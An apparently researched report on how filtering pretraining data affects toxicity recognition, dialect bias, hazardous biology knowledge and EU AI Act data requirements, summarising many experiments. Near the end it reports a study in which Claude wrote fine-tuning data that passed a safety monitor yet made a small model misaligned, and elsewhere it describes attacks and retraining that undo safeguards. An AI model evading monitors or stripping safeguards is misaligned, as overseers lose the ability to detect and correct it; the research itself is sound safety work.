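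Almost all the removal rates by dialect are for American English, but Article 10 will apply to systems that assess people in 24 official EU languages and many regional ones. A company that sells a hiring tool in Vienna can't use the C4 figures to estimate how much Austrian German a filter removed, or how much German written by people who grew up speaking Turkish.

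## What toxicity filtering does to a model's ability to recognise harm

Toxicity filters delete many of the examples from which a model could learn what abuse looks like. This may be a problem for a company that wants its model to moderate a forum, because a moderator has to recognise insults as well as avoid writing them.

Avoiding toxic output, classifying other people's text as toxic or harmless, and understanding a victim's account of abuse are three separate abilities, and filtering could improve one while damaging another. If a teenager tells a chatbot, "He said he'd kill my dog if I told anyone," a model that avoids toxic output won't threaten her in reply, and one that classifies text well will detect a threat in her message. To help her, the model must also understand that someone else made the threat and that she may be in danger.

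### Why a model might need toxic text

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space these numbers define, so a researcher can look for toxicity in a text by measuring how far its activations point in the toxicity direction. But a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap.

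*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the concepts that are rarest in the training data overlap the most with others in a model's internal representations. If a model has seen little toxic text, the direction that represents toxicity may partly coincide with the direction for, say, parts of the body. A detector that uses this direction will then flag some medical text as abuse, and a developer who suppresses it to make the model politer will also make the model worse at discussing medicine.

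The researchers call this overlap entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, with length 1, the concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i

This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one concept must have an entanglement of

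√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

or more. Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny model with 4 dimensions and 12 artificial sequences to learn, for which this minimum is 0.43. They made some of the sequences rarer than the rest. The rare sequences were more entangled at first, but their entanglement fell towards the others' level of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples of them.

There is some evidence for the same pattern in real language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) studied facts such as Paris being the capital of France. The more often the two parts of such facts appeared together in the pretraining data, the more clearly the model represented the relation between them as a direction. However, toxicity is a harder concept than capital cities because it depends on who is speaking and to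 whom.

### Models trained at different toxicity thresholds

The main early experiment is by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, and of C4 without its usual blocklist. They deleted documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 (the mildest) to 0.3 (the strictest). They also trained a model with an inverse filter, which deleted the least toxic documents.

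They tested output by giving the models prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They tested identification by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then having it classify new ones. Every model received the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference should come from pretraining. The results for C4 are below, with changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered text. The last column gives the score on the fourth round of DynaHate, a hate speech dataset designed to fool classifiers. The models did worse on this identification test than on any other.

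| Filter | Documents kept | Toxic output | Toxicity identification | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 84.2 |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0 | −0.7% | 83.4 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | 83.9 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 81.9 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |

Stricter filtering reduced toxic output much more than it reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity. The loss of that ability depended heavily on the test. At the strictest threshold, the score fell by 8.6 points on DynaHate's fourth round and by 0.9 points on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups.

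Most of the other differences in identification are small enough to be noise. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, because pretraining is expensive, and their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one of the four tests. The inverse filter beat unfiltered C4 by 2.0 points on that test. It scored higher on all four tests, which is harder to explain by chance, but the drop at the strictest threshold is the only large effect.

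The same paper has evidence against attributing that drop to how much text the strictest filter removed. A strict quality filter kept only 46 percent of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8 percent. This result also complicates the case for toxic data, because the quality filter did about as well as the inverse toxicity filter without directly selecting for toxicity. It may have favoured toxic text indirectly. Documents with high toxicity scores tended to have better quality scores, partly because books contain both polished prose and a lot of sex and swearing, and the quality filter also raised toxic output by about a tenth.

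Longpre and colleagues conclude that, during pretraining, developers should protect a model's ability to identify toxicity, and that they should reduce toxic output later. Meta reasoned similarly about Llama 2 in 2023. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, a 2023 survey by Deng, Cheng and colleagues, reports that Meta chose not to filter out all unsafe content so that the models would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. It also reports Meta's warning that the models could behave harmfully without careful post-training.

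### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic data makes later mitigation easier. They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 text fixed, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each level, with different random starting points.

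To examine how the models represent toxicity internally, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Each probe used the activations of one of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, to predict whether people had labelled a ToxiGen statement toxic. The more accurate the probe, the more clearly that head represents toxicity. Probes on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data were on average about one percentage point more accurate than those on the model trained with none (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18).

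The difference is small, but the model trained on 4chan also had more heads with especially high accuracy. Those heads matter most for steering, a technique that shifts a model's activations away from an unwanted direction while it generates text. When the researchers asked the models whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, accuracy also rose as the share of 4chan data increased.

They then applied several mitigation methods. One was a prompt telling the model to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Steering adjusted 30 attention heads at three strengths. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained with 10 percent 4chan data. Perspective scored the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The last column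 shows the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting language.

| Mitigation | Toxicity on ToxiGen, C4 only / 10% 4chan | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only / 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
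| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model without mitigation, but less toxic when both received the same mitigation, whichever method was used. The advantage ranged from about two points with supervised fine-tuning to more than ten with DPO.

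Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favours the one trained on 4chan, because steering harmed its language more. Comparing them at a similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). This may be because the probes were also trained on ToxiGen, so steering worked best on similar text. At lower losses, the 4chan model did better on both tests.

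The benefit shrank when the share of toxic data grew too large. Under steering, toxicity fell as the 4chan share rose to 10 percent and then increased, though it stayed below the C4 model's level. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15 percent 4chan data and higher at 20 percent. One plausible reason is that the untreated model becomes more toxic as the share rises, and this eventually outweighs the fact that its toxicity is easier to suppress. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10 percent as a general rule, and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. They probed only the models with 0 and 25 percent 4chan data, so the results don't show whether the representation was clearest where mitigation worked best.

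The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time against the C4 model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Even if the benefit is real, it depends on the steering being applied. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without steering, and would then have the more toxic of the two models.

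### Toxic text or informal text?

4chan differs from C4 in more than toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and full of slang and arguments, much like the comments that moderators have to assess. A model trained on 4chan might classify such comments better because it has seen more informal writing. Li and colleagues didn't compare 4chan with harmless forum posts, so their experiment can't separate the effect of informal writing from the effect of toxicity.

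*Spread Love Not Hate* (Gokhale, Kane and colleagues, 2022) did make this comparison, for Hindi and Marathi. Earlier researchers had retrained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on posts from abusive Reddit communities, and the resulting HateBERT detected abuse better than the original. Gokhale and colleagues suspected that any social media text would have helped. From 40 million tweets in each language, they selected the million most hateful, the million least hateful and a million at random. They further trained a separate copy of a BERT model on each set, then fine-tuned all the copies to detect hate speech.

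Three copies of a model were trained on hateful, random and least hateful tweets, and the copy trained on hateful tweets did best on only one of five tests. On the largest Marathi dataset, the three scores were within 0.1 points of one another. People judged about 40 percent of a sample of the random tweets to be hateful, but the least hateful tweets contained very little hate and worked about as well.

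This is the best evidence against the idea that models need toxic text in particular. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the BERT models had already learned their languages from general text that presumably included some abuse. A million extra tweets might add little to that, but a model that has never seen abuse could still be worse at recognising it. Repeating the 4chan experiment with an equal amount of harmless forum text as a control would settle the matter.

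### Later experiments

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on safe text. For the others, they added material derived from harmful web pages, starting at the beginning of training, after 20 percent of it or after 60 percent. This material included rewritten pages that explain why something is harmful, and examples of refusals. In one set of experiments, they also tagged harmful text with a special marker.

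With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training, because it was the most likely to continue a harmful request. Probes also separated safe from harmful text better when the additional material came earlier, although the effect was slight without the markers. Models therefore seem to benefit from learning about harm. But most of the material that helped was explanation and refusal rather than raw abuse, so the result doesn't support leaving hateful posts in a corpus unchanged. The models also saw different amounts of refusal data, which could explain part of the difference between them.

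O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other experiments that showed the same tendency, one of them by Li and colleagues. After safety training, models pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with their own success in removing dangerous biology knowledge, and suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

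*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that reduces toxic output during training by estimating which words in the training data make a model toxic and suppressing their influence. The method reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with an untreated model, and by up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. This weakens the argument that developers must teach a model toxicity in order to remove it later. However, these figures measure only what the model writes, and a model could achieve them while getting worse at classifying what other people write.

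Image generators offer a comparison, because developers mostly care about what they produce. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that the more unsafe images a generator had trained on, the more often it produced unsafe ones, and that filtering them out barely reduced quality. Yet generators trained without any unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining safe elements. Fine-tuning on only safe images also made unsafe output more common. Filtering therefore reduces harmful output in images as it does in text, but later training can reduce this benefit.

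### Whether the results hold for larger models

All the language models in these experiments are small. Li and colleagues trained theirs on at most 25.7 billion tokens, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion. No developer appears to have published a comparison of toxicity filters near that scale.

The theory doesn't clearly predict how model size affects entanglement. A larger model has more dimensions, so its concepts don't have to overlap as much. In the toy example, doubling the dimensions from 4 to 8 would halve the minimum entanglement from 0.43 to 0.21. But larger models also learn more concepts, which raises the minimum.

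The amount of toxic text that survives a filter may matter more than its share of the corpus. If toxic text made up 0.1 percent of a filtered corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would still be 10 billion tokens, almost twice as much as the 4chan text that Li and colleagues added at their highest setting. A large model might learn what abuse looks like from that text alone. But if a concept's share of the data determines how clearly a model represents it, a larger corpus with the same share wouldn't help.

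Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied 4chan, report the most relevant measurements in *Beyond Safe Data*. They inserted a short label after each passage, stating whether it was safe. Some models were trained with these labels in both pretraining and post-training, and others only in post-training. Those trained with labels in both stages classified text better at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But the others improved quickly with size, which suggests that larger models depend less on pretraining for this ability. The gap hadn't closed at 4 billion parameters, and commercial models are far larger.

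A mild toxicity filter therefore probably does little to weaken a large model's ability to classify abuse. The effect of a very strict filter is harder to predict, because even in Longpre and colleagues' small models, the loss was modest until the strictest threshold.

### Post-training and separate classifiers

Developers who filter pretraining data usually rely on later training to teach a model what to refuse. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content from the pretraining data, training a second copy of the model for safety, and combining what the two copies had learned. The question is whether this training can replace what the filter removed.

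Fine-tuning on labelled examples can make up for some of what filtering removes. Nghiem and Daumé (2024), in *HateCOT*, trained open models on 52,000 labelled examples with explanations of why each was or wasn't offensive, and the models got better at detecting offensive content on three benchmarks. But when Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples, the strictly filtered model still lagged behind.

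*Beyond Safe Data* suggests how large the remaining gap might be. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with safety labels only in post-training caught 80 percent of unsafe responses, while one trained with labels in pretraining too caught 91 percent. Precision fell from 98 to 95 percent, so slightly more of the second model's warnings were false. Both models were trained on the same underlying text, a corpus of educational web pages. The improvement came from the labels rather than from extra toxic material, so a developer may be able to recover some of a model's ability to recognise harm without restoring the deleted data.

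A developer can also leave the recognition of harm to a separate guardrail. The main model then doesn't need to classify abuse, so the developer can filter its pretraining data more strictly. This is a reasonable design for a chatbot, but guardrails are often fine-tuned language models themselves. MD-Judge, for example, is built on the open model Mistral-7B. If every available model were pretrained on a strictly filtered corpus, guardrails built on those models would start with the same weakness in recognising harm.

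A guardrail also needs real examples of abuse. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) describes training models to rewrite toxic text politely, using toxic examples written by AI instead of people. These models all did worse than one trained on human examples, mainly because the AI repeated the same few insults, whereas the human examples contained 390 different ones. So a developer that deletes toxic text from its pretraining data still has reason to keep a copy for training its classifiers.

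Existing guardrails are far from perfect. Stranisci and colleagues' audit measured how closely three of them agreed with the Shutterstock blocklist, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two scored 0.50 and the third 0.25, so a guardrail with billions of parameters can partly reproduce the results of a word list. In a sample of mostly difficult cases, the audit's two readers would have kept 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. Among sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 22 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. If a developer uses such a guardrail to compensate for a biased filter, it may disadvantage the same groups again.

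### Dialect bias in the tests

Perspective can mistake harmless African American English for abuse, a weakness that affects the tests of output as well as the filters. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to remove toxic documents and to score what the models wrote, and Li and colleagues also scored output with it. A model that writes less of the dialect would therefore look less toxic even if it insulted people just as often. This could explain some of the measured improvement from filtering, but neither paper breaks down its scores by dialect, so the size of the effect is unknown.

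Tests of identification depend on human labels, so a model can score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 comments, 100 are harmless comments in African American English, and labellers have wrongly marked 30 of these as toxic. Two models give the same answers except on those 30, which one model labels toxic and the other correctly labels harmless. The first model scores 3 percentage points higher, which is larger than the average difference Longpre and colleagues found at any threshold except the strictest.

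This bias could make filtering look either better or worse than it is. A model that has seen little of a dialect may flag harmless comments in it as toxic, and a biased test would count those flags as correct. A model trained on 4chan may learn to associate the names of minorities with abuse, and the same test could count this as better recognition. Researchers could find out which is happening by having speakers of the dialect relabel the test comments and by reporting false positives for each dialect separately.

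### Accounts written by victims

Researchers have studied toxic output and toxicity classification much more than whether models understand victims' accounts. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this understanding, and good scores on their tests don't guarantee it. Many benchmarks would count a classifier as correct if it marked the teenager's message about her dog as violent, but she gets no help if the chatbot then refuses to discuss violence.

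The two kinds of recognition also need different training data. 4chan contains a lot of abuse from the perpetrator's point of view, but probably few careful accounts of living with a violent partner. Such accounts appear in support forums, court records, memoirs and news interviews, and filters are likely to delete some of them because of their vocabulary. Adding 4chan posts would not replace this material. If a developer's filter could tell a report of abuse from abuse itself, the developer could keep much of this material while still deleting most abuse.

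An artificial experiment in *Beyond Safe Data* gives some idea of what a developer loses by deleting descriptions of harm along with instructions for causing it. The researchers invented a set of drugs and their effects, then trained small models on text about them. One filter removed only text stating which drug would cause a given injury. A stricter filter also removed descriptions of harmful side effects. It made the model much harder to misuse but lowered the model's accuracy on harmless questions from 73 to 54 percent. Invented drug facts differ greatly from survivors' testimony, and the stricter filter removed more text overall, so the figures can't be applied to real pretraining data. Still, descriptions of harm evidently taught the model things it needed for ordinary questions.

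A direct test would use pairs of messages that contain the same threat, one from the person making it and one from the person receiving it. Researchers could ask models trained on filtered text and models trained on unfiltered text who is in danger, what has happened and what kind of help would be appropriate. Victims or support workers would need to judge the answers, because a polite reply can get a low toxicity score whether or not the model has understood the situation.

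## What removing hazardous knowledge achieves and costs

Abuse consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model can learn the words used in insults from almost any text. Dangerous biology depends more on exact facts that appear in relatively few documents, so a model may never learn them if a developer deletes those documents from its training data. But people who treat infections and make vaccines need much of the same biology, and a filter can't remove it only for people who would misuse it.

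### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as relevant to biological threats. A language model picked out technical terms from each paper and checked whether each term by itself indicated a biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. A document containing at least two of these terms goes on to the second stage of filtering.

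A classifier called ModernBERT then decides whether to delete the document. The team trained it on about 198,000 examples, including the expert-labelled papers and web pages labelled by a language model. Because the same information can appear outside scientific papers, they added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier reads a long document in pieces and rejects all of it if any piece scores above the threshold, so a long document has more chances to be rejected.

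The blocklist alone cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents, so the classifier had to process only the rest. The two-stage filtering, including preparing the classifier, added an estimated 0.83 percent to the computation for training.

The strong filter deleted every document with at least two listed terms, without using a classifier. This removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. The weak filter worked the same way for most of the training, but used the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens, which contained many more scientific papers. In that stage, it removed 4.96 percent of documents, compared with 9.36 percent for the strong filter.

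### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either filtered or unfiltered text. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same amount.

None of the tests measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The main one, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless facts related to dangerous work. It is easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent. Three other language models scored at least 50 percent without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed every question that all three could answer correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options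 together.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Proxy questions, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than the 25 percent expected from guessing on the proxy questions. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance, though some of that may be skill at eliminating implausible answers.

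The weak filter's higher average on general benchmarks is probably not a result of filtering. Nearly all of the gain comes from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The filtered models' scores on that benchmark varied by almost seven points.

In the final stage, the strong filter deleted nearly twice as many documents as the weaker one, but average scores on the proxy questions were only half a point lower, so most of the extra deletion at that stage achieved very little.

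### Retraining and prompting

The filtered models' main advantage was that further training didn't easily undo their protection. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. When retrained on hazardous biology, the filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as earlier post-training safeguards had. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

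This is a large relative improvement, but the researchers acknowledge that it is modest in absolute terms, because anyone who can start retraining a model can usually afford to continue. They expect obtaining good hazardous data to be harder, because it takes expertise and money.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tests filtering on models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. Removing viral proteins before training made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. Further training on the removed sequences, most of which are public, restored the ability with little compute. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is also hard to find elsewhere.

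Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well because they could still understand what they read. This matters for any chatbot that can search the web. The researchers argue that the model adds little, since someone who can find a document with a search tool could read it themselves. That is less convincing for a novice who needs the document explained. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much harder to misuse in this way, though no combination of defences withstood every attack.

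### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering gives lasting protection against dangerous knowledge, but not against toxicity, because knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents. Propensities, which are tendencies such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, don't require specialized facts.

To test this, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which had been trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and a prompt full of bad examples induced undesirable behavior in it much more easily. The result fits the hypothesis, but it comes from a single pair of small models. The biology models also differed from these in size, training data and type of filter, any of which could explain part of the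 contrast. A fairer test would remove a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus and attack both models in the same way.

In the toxicity experiments, the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried cut toxic output by about half. Filtering clearly can change a propensity, then, but that change hasn't reliably survived attacks. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about durability than as a claim that filtering works only on knowledge.

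In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) offer an explanation for the difference. They removed medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could still distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, probably because medical text was unlike the data they were trained on. Toxic text doesn't stand out in this way, because most of its words also appear in harmless contexts in the training data.

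But the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A model may therefore recognise a subject missing from its training data without being able to tell apart the topics within it. A model trained without virology might be able to tell that a question is about viruses, but not whether it concerns a vaccine or a weapon. Its developer would then have to make it refuse both kinds of question or attempt both.

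Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. When they had deleted whole documents from the pretraining data, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Removing individual words or parts of words instead largely avoided this problem.

If knowledge comes from only a few documents, the few that a developer's filter misses may be enough for a model to learn it. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French phrases inside English documents. Hazardous facts could get past a filter in the same way, as a paragraph in an otherwise ordinary page.

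### Anthropic's experiments

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (±0.4 points for each figure). Since guessing scores 25 percent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance.

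At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues compared classifiers for separating harmful documents from harmless ones. A large model following written instructions scored best, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second check on documents the small one had flagged. With this check, filtering no longer reduced hazardous knowledge in the model trained on the filtered data, and that model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. The team suspects that its test documents, which a language model had written, didn't resemble real web pages. Developers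 therefore need to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works, even if the filter scores well on a test set.

The Anthropic team showed that filtering can remove hazardous knowledge selectively, but didn't test whether retraining could restore it.

### Larger models

Later experiments suggest that filtering has a larger effect as models grow. With document filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the gap was smaller for smaller models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. Maiwald and colleagues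 found the same pattern in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Filtered models can improve with size even as they fall further behind unfiltered models. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models gained 36 percent as much from increased size as the unfiltered models did. The risk depends on what a model can do, so a very large filtered model could be more dangerous than a small unfiltered one.

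Filtering may also get harder as models grow. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so fewer missed documents might be enough to teach them a dangerous fact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unresolved whether larger models will need increasingly extensive filtering.

No developer appears to have published a comparison at the scale of current commercial models. O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he hadn't seen much about data filtering from developers of open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Filtering is better established for specialised biology models. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect plants and animals,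 including humans, from its training data.

### Lost medicine and biology

O'Brien and colleagues examined a small random sample of the documents their weak filter deleted from the final stage after a classifier check. The sample included a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from people with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics. Other documents had nothing to do with biology, such as a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The filter also deleted an English–French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suggest that mistakes of this kind may occur because the classifier was trained only on English.

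They acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. When they raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the blocklist alone. So the classifier rated as harmless about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist alone deleted. The classifier makes mistakes too, but it would have to be very poor for most of those deletions to be necessary.

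The weak filter's threshold was 0.0105. If the scores were true probabilities, the earlier formula for the right threshold would imply that keeping a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. That ratio might be reasonable for instructions that could start a pandemic, but it is much harder to defend for facts that merely appear in the same papers. The team trained and released a model with the milder threshold of 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so it isn't clear how much the extra deletions improved safety.

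Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to finding these losses. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check whether harmless biology knowledge survived filtering. They left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap with the proxy questions. This kept the measures of safety and usefulness separate, but it also excluded the legitimate subjects closest to the filter's target. Rare subjects also hardly affect a benchmark score. If 5 of 10,000 questions concern a particular disease, removing all knowledge of it lowers the score by at most 0.05 percentage points.

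The losses may also be uneven. Infectious diseases cause a larger share of illness in poorer countries, so a filter aimed at pathogens will probably delete more of the medical writing relevant to those countries than of the writing on conditions such as heart disease. None of these studies measured this effect. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, much of the lost performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, apparently because the unfiltered models had been best at those and so most useful to researchers studying them.

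A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical answers, including one that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer that accidentally removes medical text may therefore get a model that gives bad advice instead of sending people to a doctor.

### Weaker defences

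Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that knowledge of virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or help someone design a deadly pathogen. Similarly, a description of a software flaw helps both the attacker and the person trying to fix it. Deleting such text from training data weakens both sides, though not necessarily equally. An attacker may need to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find as many as possible. A capable attacker can also switch to a different model, whereas a hospital or small company may depend on whichever one its supplier provides.

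Hacking also doesn't fit neatly into the division between knowledge and propensities. Some attacks depend on precise facts about one program, but much of the skill comes from understanding ordinary code. A filter would have to remove a lot of harmless programming material to keep a model from learning that skill, which would make the model worse at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate.

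### What content screening misses

Filtering out text about a dangerous subject can leave other text that contributes to a dangerous ability, though how much it contributes varies by task. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted data about non-viral proteins restored part of the lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations. But their models depended heavily on data from the virus family concerned for the more basic task of predicting viral sequences.

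Content screening can also miss text that changes a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude could write fine-tuning data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaved against its developers' intentions.

### Can data with a deliberate gap be "complete"?

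Under Article 10, completeness depends on a system's intended purpose, so a deliberate gap in the training data isn't always a defect. A tool that marks school essays doesn't need information on growing viruses, but a medical device that helps doctors diagnose infections needs the hepatitis research that O'Brien and colleagues' filter deleted.

Much of the gap in the device's data is accidental, and its provider could fill it with ordinary medical papers. That would be enough under the fine-tuning reading of Article 10, and it needn't make the model more dangerous if someone checks that the new papers don't restore the knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

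The conflict is sharper for a system that needs the hazardous knowledge, such as one that helps a specialised laboratory assess new virus strains. If such a system counts as high-risk, its data can't be both complete for that purpose and free of the dangerous material. Article 10 requires completeness only "to the best extent possible", but including the filtered-out papers is technically possible. The provider would have to argue that "possible" allows it to exclude them for safety reasons, perhaps by pointing to the Act's duties on systemic risk. That interpretation is reasonable, but no authority has confirmed it.

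The requirement for data to be free of errors more clearly rules out the alternative of training models on deliberately false information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried this with false biology, hoping to make dangerous knowledge harder to learn. It worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions. Even if it had worked, a provider of a high-risk medical system could hardly defend adding invented facts about disease to its training data.

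Another option is to supply the missing documents in the prompt, where filtered models can still read them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies running models on their own servers could give only trusted users access to these documents. Under the Act, documents in a prompt aren't training data, because they aren't used to adjust the model's parameters. The system could then give good answers about hepatitis even though its training data would formally remain incomplete.

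## Ways to limit harm without deleting whole documents

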